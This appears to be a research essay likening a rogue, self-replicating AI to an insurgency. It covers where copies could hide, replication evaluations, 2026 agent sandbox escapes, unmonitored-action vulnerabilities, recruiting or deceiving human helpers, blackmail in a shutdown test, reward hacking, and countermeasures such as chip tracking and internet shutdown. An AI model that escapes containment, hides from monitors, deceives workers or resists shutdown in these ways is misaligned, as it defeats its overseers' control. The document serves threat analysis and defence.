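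Recovery would be easier for an AI than for rebels such as the Greek communists, who needed camps and supplies across the border. A stored copy of an AI takes up only disk space, and it has all its old skills once it is running on chips again. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a hunted system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the authorities relax.

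A rogue AI would find it hard to improve itself unnoticed. Training a new frontier model ties up thousands of chips for weeks, much as a guerrilla training camp keeps many people in one place. Adjusting an existing model takes far fewer chips.

Copies in different places would also need to exchange messages to act together. An ordinary internet connection is enough for that, so it is difficult to cut the copies off from one another without cutting off everyone else.

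### Hosts that don't know, can't act or agree

RAND's categories of rebel sanctuary fit the possible hosts of a rogue AI only loosely:

| Host | Nearest RAND category | What would end the sanctuary |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the AI is there | None | Someone tells the owner |
| Knows but cannot act | Involuntary | Outside help, or a decision to accept the harm of a shutdown |
| Consents | Voluntary | Pressure or force against the host |

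RAND had no category for a host that doesn't know it is sheltering insurgents, because several hundred armed men are hard to overlook for long. The owner of computers used by a rogue AI, however, would probably be unaware of it in most cases. A company that rents out servers can see who pays and how much power the machines draw, but it doesn't usually inspect what its customers run, and customers with trade secrets or medical records would object if it did. This sanctuary is also fragile, because a single warning to the owner can end it.

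Owners who know about the AI should rarely be unable to act, because they can shut down their servers. It could still happen if a shutdown would do too much harm, for example if the AI shared servers with a hospital's records. Governments are more likely to be in this position. A government might know that copies were running in a foreign data centre but be unable to enter it, just as the Afghan police couldn't make arrests in Quetta.

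Hosts that consent most resemble RAND's voluntary hosts, and the rebels those hosts sheltered won most often. But RAND also counted hosts that merely tolerated rebels as voluntary. By that rule, an owner who suspects a rogue AI is using their compute but prefers not to check is a voluntary host, although the owner might honestly claim not to know. RAND's win rates therefore can't be applied to any of these hosts.

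Other governments could threaten a host that agreed to shelter the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. It also points out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. A threat of sabotage might work on a willing host, as Turkey's threat worked on Syria in 1998, but it would not work on an owner who doesn't know the AI is there.

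The threat also has to be directed at the right country. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to work out who was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

### Why scattered copies are hard to clear

In one scenario, a rogue AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies. It would have no headquarters to raid, and a single surviving copy could start again. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites an early analysis of "rogue replication" as an example of this scenario. Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published that analysis in 2024.

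Some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose investigators have the same chance of finding each copy, and that finding one doesn't help them find the others:

| Chance of finding each copy | Chance of finding all 10 | Chance of finding all 100 | Chance of finding all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Investigators who find 99 copies in every 100 would still probably miss at least one out of a hundred.

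The assumption that each copy is found or missed independently is doubtful. If all the copies share a telltale sign, finding one could expose the rest, as one captured membership list can destroy an underground movement. But a few copies might be with hosts who refuse searches, and even skilled searchers would then miss them.

A last surviving copy would also be in a weak position. It would be back to the size of a proto-insurgency and would have to get more chips while governments and companies were looking for it. If they missed one copy, the danger wouldn't be over, but they would still be far from defeated.

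### What tests have measured

Whether an AI could spread in this way depends on skills that researchers can test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a set of 20 evaluations of these skills, called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models reached more than 60 percent by summer 2025.

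The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and compute. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access to those machines. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

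Success at separate steps can make the whole task look easier than it is. If an AI has to get through four steps and has a 60 percent chance at each, it completes all four 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent a step, it completes them 66 percent of the time, so moderate progress on each step greatly raises the overall chance of success. An AI could try again after a failure, but each failure gives someone another chance to spot it.

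These results cover models released up to October 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since then. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The test measured hacking rather than replication, but it means that the 2025 models' weakness at later steps is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

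METR has since turned to what AI systems might do inside the companies that build them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's 2026 findings, explains why a model might take extra compute without permission. Developers reward models for solving hard problems by whatever means they can find, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. On this account, an AI might start running where it shouldn't just to get more computing power to finish its work, even if it had no wish for freedom.

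### How much compute would be enough

A rogue AI would need very little compute to survive and a great deal to train a successor. Suppose that one running copy needs a server with eight advanced chips, and that training a new frontier model takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so

training time = 10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × number of chips) seconds

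| Chips | Copies running at once | Time to train a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 99 years |
| 1,400 | 175 | almost 6 years |
| 140,000 | 17,500 | 3 weeks |

Ten copies of the AI could fit in a corner of one server room. Training would probably take longer than estimated on chips scattered over many sites, because they work together badly. It would take less time if the AI found training methods that need less compute, or only adjusted the model it already has.

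The largest number in the table is an actual estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached the country illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would be about 1 percent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, which the research group Epoch AI put at more than 15 million chips, counted in H100 equivalents. A few large companies, mostly American, own most of this stock.

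Smuggled chips may still be monitored. The American government may not know where they are, but their buyers do, and have good reason to keep strangers from using them, given what they paid. Even a chip in a registered American data centre is unmonitored if nobody checks what it runs. Counts of missing chips are therefore a poor guide to how much compute an AI could use unseen, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that.

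Large sites are at least easy to find. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

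If outsiders can estimate the capacity of such sites, governments presumably can too, but they can't see from outside which programs are running. A gap in capacity that matters a great deal in a race between two countries matters little to an AI that needs only a few dozen chips to survive. Even 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre is far more than that.

The rules on who may use chips also focus on large users. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. To comply, an operator has to know who its biggest customers are, but presumably not what they run. A broader American proposal from January 2024 would require cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including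 small ones, but it too concerns who the customers are rather than what they do.

### Agents outside their test environments

In 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environments where companies were training or testing them. One such incident at OpenAI in July involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named that incident as one of two signs of growing risk. The other was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running AI safely.

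A second escape followed on 20 September. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it had contained the incident. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

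During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company hadn't known about, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Owners of affected machines therefore had no reason to suspect that they were vulnerable.

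By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, BNN Bloomberg reported. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had also disclosed cases in which agents left test environments and hacked other systems.

A rogue AI would have a sanctuary only if a copy could keep running somewhere its developer couldn't see or reach. An agent that gets onto the internet from its developer's servers doesn't have one yet, because it still depends on machines that the developer can switch off.

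That place could be inside the company, which would make it more like an internal sanctuary. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

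OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a system that tracks every research job in which a model is producing output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It should keep working when other systems fail, and it stops the models if it breaks down itself. This design addresses the kind of failure that TechSpot reported in September. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, which is usually the hard part. The system also covers only OpenAI's research machines, so it couldn't stop a copy of a model running anywhere else.

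The company has also proposed stricter rules for itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. This documentation would be based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different controls for each stage, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring once staff start to use a model.

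These measures resemble a government's efforts to catch a rebel group before it reaches the hills. They take few resources compared with anything that might work later, but they work only if every developer of capable models takes similar care.

### Tracking chips and checking customers

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips as reliably as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. They propose that states monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips that can report their location. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and hostile states, but investigators could use the same records to see where to look for a rogue AI.

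They consider adding location reporting to a chip's built-in software a well-defined engineering problem. They expect it to be harder to enforce export controls, persuade allies to share reports of suspicious shipments, and confirm that owners have really destroyed old chips. Obsolete chips matter because an AI that needed only to survive could manage with hardware that no leading company still wants.

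Buyers may also distrust chips that monitor them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. If American chips carry such features, China has one more reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips American tracking wouldn't cover. The comparison with uranium is also strained, because few people need enriched uranium, while hospitals, banks and universities have ordinary uses for AI chips.

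Even a perfect register of chips would show only where they are. To find a rogue AI, someone, most obviously the cloud company, would have to check what the chips are running. Checking customers' identities would give investigators a name to contact. But passing identity checks is one of the skills that RepliBench measures, so the checks may become less reliable as models improve. A person could also rent the machines for the AI under their real name. Inspecting the programs themselves would catch more, but it would greatly reduce customers' privacy, and many would presumably move to countries without such inspections.

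International agreement is important because a rogue AI needs only one permissive country. Albania couldn't supply the whole Greek communist army after Tito closed Yugoslavia's border, but almost any country could supply ten servers. Gruetzemacher considers coordination between countries essential when an AI's copies have crossed borders, and notes that the alternative is to violate other states' sovereignty.

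States have some reason to agree to inspections, since none gains from an AI that nobody controls. But inspectors who can see what runs in a data centre can also see a rival's military and commercial work. A narrower agreement might be easier to reach, such as a duty to shut down specified machines when another government presents evidence that a rogue AI is running on them. Each host government would still have to judge whether the evidence was genuine.

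### Last resorts

Vermeer examined three options the United States could carry out quickly and alone if tracking had failed and an AI had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. None of them looks reliable.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics. Each pulse would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-clad building without windows can cut it to a tenth of its strength. Data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

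Another option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate. One way is to disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because many networks keep local copies of the records, most lookups would fail only after about a day. Human users rely on the names, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping the main networks from exchanging routes would be more effective, although many of those networks are outside American control.

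Physically disconnecting the whole internet is not feasible. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned, as well as satellites and private lines. Vermeer thinks closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. That would badly damage banking, public safety and other essential services, and the AI might still find other routes.

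The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools that either use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or hunt it down and delete it. These tools would be more selective, but they are almost entirely speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

All of these options are for cases where nobody knows where the copies are. If investigators can identify specific machines, Vermeer thinks a more limited response, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better. Tracking chips and checking customers are valuable in large part because they could make this limited response possible.

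Shutting down the internet would also only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that governments that restore services too early will be back where they started. Rebels behind a closed border similarly hope to outlast the army.

Governments can take steps in advance to limit the harm a shutdown would cause. Gruetzemacher suggests protecting supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders are more likely to act in time if they expect that harm to be manageable. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Preparation is expensive, though, and a government has to pay for it before any rogue AI has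 done much harm.

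## Human allies of a rogue AI

A rogue AI could survive on ten rented servers, but somebody has to sign the rental contract, and somebody has to replace a part when it fails. Stolen accounts might be enough for a while. To last longer the AI would probably need people, and it could look for them in the same places as rebels do:

| Kind of helper | What the AI would gain | What would end the help |
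|---|---|---|
| Paid | Physical work, a legal name on contracts and bank accounts | The money runs out, or someone offers more |
| Deceived | The same, from people with nothing to report | They find out whom they work for |
| Coerced | Access to guarded systems, silence | They go to the police |
| Believers | Political cover, unpaid work, silence | They lose interest or change their minds |
| Sponsors | Compute, money, protection from the law | Their interests change |

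### Hired hands

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is one of the best-documented cases of an AI hiring and managing people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, took out a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Andon Labs' founders told Good Morning America that they watched the hiring but did not step in.

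Luna was a poor manager, though newer models may do better. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, and it lost the staff rota the day after opening. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look the policy up, and humans then reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

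Luna could also rely on a company's legal standing, which a rogue AI would lack. Andon Labs signed the lease, and *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company formally employs the shop's two full-time workers. A rogue AI would need a person or company to sign leases and employ workers for it. That person or company would be its most valuable helper and the easiest for investigators to trace.

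An AI can use an online marketplace to hire people for single errands. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly visible there on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through software rather than the website. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. This doesn't prove that an AI was acting alone, because a person can write a program that posts jobs. The median pay was $25, and the tasks included photographing a glacier and delivering an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time.

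The typical job attracted 29 applications, so many people were willing to do such work. But much less of it seems to have been done, since the posters had filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places on offer (the study's figures are inconsistent on the exact share).

Wages would be a small part of a rogue AI's costs. Renting 80 chips, enough for ten copies, at $2 per chip per hour would cost $1.4 million a year, and paying someone $100,000 a year to hold the contracts would add only 7 percent. But people who work for an AI just for the money resemble the opportunists in Weinstein's theory of rebel recruitment, and the police can pay them too.

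### Helpers who don't know

Workers who don't know that their employer is an AI can't report it. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 jobs were labelled "human", including all 99 that had come through software. Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that putting this in a job advertisement would confuse candidates and deter good ones. In an early test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

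An AI could also divide a job among people who each see little of it. One might open an account, another collect a parcel and a third plug in a machine. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares this to heist films in which only the leader knows the whole plan. Workers who don't know they are part of a crime may lack criminal intent, and an AI can't be guilty because the law does not treat it as a person. Krook concludes that it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible.

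Deception also undermines the model of informing that Berman and colleagues tested in Iraq, which assumes that someone in the community knows who the rebels are. Villagers can usually recognise an armed stranger, but a courier paid $25 through an app has no similar sign of who the employer is. Deceived helpers are therefore probably the most useful kind for a small rogue AI. But their help is easily lost, because a curious worker can ask to meet the employer, and one who discovers the truth may feel cheated and go to the police.

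### Threats

An AI might blackmail an engineer into giving it access that it could not buy. In simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. The executive was fictional, and the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the test is better evidence that a model might try blackmail than that the blackmail would work.

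Blackmail victims can go to the police, and every new demand gives them another reason to. Rebels likewise risk losing the people they force to serve. Fighters abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army ran away when they could, even though armed men guarded them. An AI with no one there to guard its helpers would find it even harder to stop them from leaving.

### Can an AI talk people into helping?

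*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 AI models were with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. Both methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

AI can now persuade better than people who do it for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human experts in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift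 by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI won largely because it could write so much so quickly. When limited to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. An AI that wanted lasting allies would therefore have to keep talking to them, which would be easy if it had enough compute.

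Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the increase came from people who already sympathised with the cause. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that got the most signatures.

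These results probably overstate how many people a rogue AI could recruit. The researchers paid participants to have the conversations, while a rogue AI would first have to get strangers to listen. Signing a petition also carries almost no risk, but renting servers for a fugitive AI could lead to prison.

A few people will do something far more dangerous if a chatbot encourages them. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told his chatbot companion on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen. According to Krook, the chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook's article says Buckingham Palace). The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he went ahead. We can't tell from one case how common such people are, but an AI that talks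 to millions may need only a few of them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users have already campaigned to save a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the old model back within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion or friend, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so post counts can make a campaign look larger than it is.

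The campaign continued after its first success. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they dealt with the model's behavior, OpenAI's management of it, and access to it. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The protests had kept the model available for at most six more months, but that would be a long time for a rogue AI trying to copy itself elsewhere.

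GPT-4o does not seem to have organised any of this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model good at responding to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A model that deliberately cultivated its users might get more support from them.

The protesters, however, were asking a company to keep offering a legal product. Many mainly objected to losing a choice they had paid for. Lai found that posts about lost choice tended to use the language of users' rights, which is different from demanding freedom for the model. Nothing in either study suggests that users tried to steal GPT-4o or run it in secret.

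Opinion surveys also show both sympathy for AI and opposition to it. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, found in 2023 that 38 percent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. A rogue AI could probably find sympathisers, but more people would want it shut down.

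### States and companies as sponsors

A government could give a rogue AI far more than any individual could, including protection from the police. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to want advanced AI for economic strength and new weapons, such as cyberweapons that could disable a rival's infrastructure. A government that had fallen behind in AI might see an escaped AI as a way to catch up if it was better than any AI the government had.

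States may also support rogue AIs to hide where their own attacks come from. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an online scenario from 2025, there are 100,000 rogue AIs in the world by November 2026. A fifth of them are working on cyberwarfare, and most of those have state resources, partly for this reason. The figures are fictional, and nothing on that scale had come to light by early December 2026.

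A state that can run its own capable model has little reason to shelter a rogue AI it doesn't control. Salehyan and colleagues found that states tend to back moderately strong rebels. A rogue AI might not fit that description, since it might be too small to offer a powerful state anything, or strong enough to be useful but unwilling to take orders. Weaker states without good models seem more likely to sponsor one.

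Companies could help for profit. In the same scenario, a cloud provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of compute with cryptocurrency and realises the customer is probably an AI. Reporting it would likely lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the model and sells access to it. A company could also sponsor an AI by accident, if it thought the AI on its servers was working for the company when it was mostly working for itself.

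Sponsors often overestimate their control. The militants whom Pakistan backed in Kashmir kept fighting when Pakistan wanted calm. This mistake would be easier to make with an AI, because an AI that depends on its host has good reason to obey until it no longer needs the host. Years of obedience would therefore be weak evidence that the host could control it later. The officials in charge would also want to report success, and secrecy would keep out most people who might question them. A race with a rival state would leave the officials less time to consider doubts.

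In the insurgencies RAND studied, rebels who lost their state sponsor rarely won, but this may not hold for a rogue AI. A sponsor of rebels can usually stop the supplies, as Iran did when it dropped the Iraqi Kurds in 1975, whereas a government that hosts a capable AI can switch off only the copies it knows about. An AI that has copied itself abroad and earns its own money is more like UNITA, which funded itself with diamonds after losing most of its foreign help.

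The host might also be unwilling to switch the AI off if its army or banks depended on it. RAND's figures therefore probably overstate what a sponsor could achieve by changing its mind. They would be a better guide if the host had kept the AI on isolated machines from the start and never let it hold money, but those limits would make the AI much less useful to its sponsor.

### Would there be many allies?

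In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could easily find human allies. He thought they could recruit people through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises, for example that the AIs would probably end up in charge and would treat their helpers well. Allies could then rent servers and buy property for the AIs. The authorities would have trouble detecting this because the property would officially belong to a human. Karnofsky also thought that AIs might make a deal with a government.

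Karnofsky's argument assumes a very large number of AIs. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, and he supposed that AIs around the world would work together against people. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his argument leaves out geopolitics and how messy real events would be.

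The assumed number of copies matters even more for recruitment. A promise of rewards after victory appeals only to people who expect the AI to win, and few would expect that of ten copies on rented servers. Such an AI would have to rely on money and deception, as many small armed groups do.

It would also take a risk with everyone it approached openly. Suppose that each person either helps, reports the AI or does nothing, and that the AI approaches 50 people. The shares who help and report are invented:

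| Whom the AI approaches | Share who would help | Share who would report it | Chance that at least one of 50 helps | Chance that at least one of 50 reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | 0.5% | 2% | 22% | 64% |
| Known sympathisers | 5% | 0.2% | 92% | 10% |

The AI is much more likely to get an informer than a helper if it approaches strangers, but the odds are reversed if it approaches sympathisers. This is partly why rebels recruit through families and old army units. An AI that had read thousands of a person's messages might be able to pick out sympathisers quite well. The petition experiments also suggest that AI persuaders are best at mobilising people who already agree.

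A rogue AI would probably have few human allies, because most people distrust AI and helping a rogue one would be dangerous. But it wouldn't need a mass movement to survive. A handful of people willing to host it and keep quiet would be enough.

### Who would notice, and whom would they tell?

Those who handle a rogue AI's money and machines, such as data centre technicians and staff at banks and cloud companies, are best placed to notice it. Job marketplaces could notice it too. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the RentAHuman posts, and these flagged 51 abusive jobs and only one harmless one. A careful AI could get around such rules by rewording its advertisements.

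Noticing isn't enough if silence pays better. A cloud company's decision is simpler than the one that villagers face in the informing model. It reports if

reward for reporting + (chance of being caught × penalty for silence) > profit from the customer

Suppose the AI pays a company $1.4 million a year and 30 percent of that, or $420,000, is profit. If there is no reward for reporting the AI and a 5 percent chance of being caught for staying silent, the penalty has to exceed $8.4 million before reporting makes financial sense for the company. Compensating the company for the lost business would give it the same incentive to report without a huge fine.

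Laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 make reporting easier, but mostly for people who work at AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It bars retaliation against employees who deal with such risks. It also requires the office to set up a way for the public to report incidents, the closest equivalent to the anonymous tip lines that worked in Iraq.

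California's definition of an incident might not cover an AI that escaped quietly and hurt nobody. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Early insurgencies benefit in a similar way when officials mistake their first attacks for banditry.

The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to treat a model copying itself out of their systems as a serious incident and to report it within five days. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act that they learn about through their work. But a technician who finds a strange program on a server may not know whether anyone has breached the Act.

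Public incident databases record events too late to serve as tip lines. For example, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry about Luna in its AI incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of events the press had already covered. Such records help researchers see patterns, but a warning about a hidden AI has to reach someone who can cut the power.

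Punishing helpers could make them less likely to come forward. Krook wants hired workers to be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be guilty even without criminal intent. This would encourage them to ask who is hiring them. But a courier who realised after three deliveries that they were working for a rogue AI would have to confess to a crime to report the AI. Uganda dealt with a similar problem by offering amnesty to rebels who renounced violence, and governments could offer the same to anyone who reports a rogue AI they have helped.

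## Where the comparison between rebels and rogue AI fails

People who think a rogue AI would be hard to remove sometimes cite insurgents as evidence. Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, did so in an online discussion prompted by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024). Segerie argued that safety researchers were neglecting AIs that copy themselves in the wild, and called for a non-proliferation treaty.

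Wijk imagined a rogue AI that splits into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Each cell would work out its own security, so one cell's mistake would not expose the others. Wijk thought such an AI could plausibly survive because insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate completely.

This claim is only about survival. Wijk did not argue that rogue AIs would get even 5 percent of the world's AI chips or that they could take over. Wijk also expected their position to worsen as suppliers handled new chips more carefully.

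Sceptics in the discussion replied that a fugitive AI would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models to stay relevant, while hiding and using far less compute. Running more copies would make it easier to find. Others doubted that governments would hunt it if it did little visible harm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that an AI too clumsy to survive as a fugitive could still do serious damage from inside the company that built it, and Wijk agreed.

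The historical part of Wijk's argument has selection bias because it leaves out groups that collapsed early, like most of those Lewis found in Uganda.

### Do cells help rebels?

RAND's 2010 data allow a rough test, because its analysts recorded whether the main rebel group in each war had a tight chain of command or a looser network:

| Rebels' structure | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
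|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 20 | 18 | 11 | 8 | 53% | 41% |
| Part hierarchy, part network | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 33% |
| Networked | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 30% | 18% |

(The table has one rebel win too few.)

Networked rebels won 3 of 10 decided cases, and hierarchical ones won 20 of 38. With so few networks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. RAND also warns that weak groups may form networks because they can't enforce a hierarchy, in which case the structure is a sign of weakness rather than its cause. Many wars could have been classified as either networked or hierarchical.

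Cities may also explain part of the gap. Urban rebels tend to form networks, and rebels won 7 of 27 decided cases in countries where at least 40 percent of people lived in cities, compared with 19 of 27 in less urbanised countries.

Governments defeated networked insurgencies about as often as they defeated hierarchical ones, 7 of 24 compared with 18 of 57. If the networks were weaker to begin with, their structure may have helped them avoid defeat, but it doesn't seem to have helped them win. RAND found that some successful networks needed at least a brief period of hierarchy to finish the war, though Algeria's war of independence may be an exception.

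### The Tupamaros

The Tupamaros of Uruguay had a structure much like the one Wijk describes. They began organising in 1963 to replace a government they considered corrupt with a communist system of self-management. Uruguay has little wild country to hide in, and half its people lived in the capital, Montevideo, so the Tupamaros fought there.

A central committee coordinated columns of 30 to 50 people, each divided into cells of five to ten. Every column gathered its own intelligence, kept its own supplies and could carry out attacks alone. In theory, a single surviving column could have rebuilt the whole movement.

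The security services broke up the Tupamaros in a fairly short, brutal campaign and imprisoned most of their leaders. By then the group had alienated the public. It had forced people to listen to speeches at gunpoint, and its refusal to negotiate over hostages led some to blame it for the army's crackdown. RAND notes that other urban movements also collapsed quickly once they began to lose, whereas rural ones usually faded over years.

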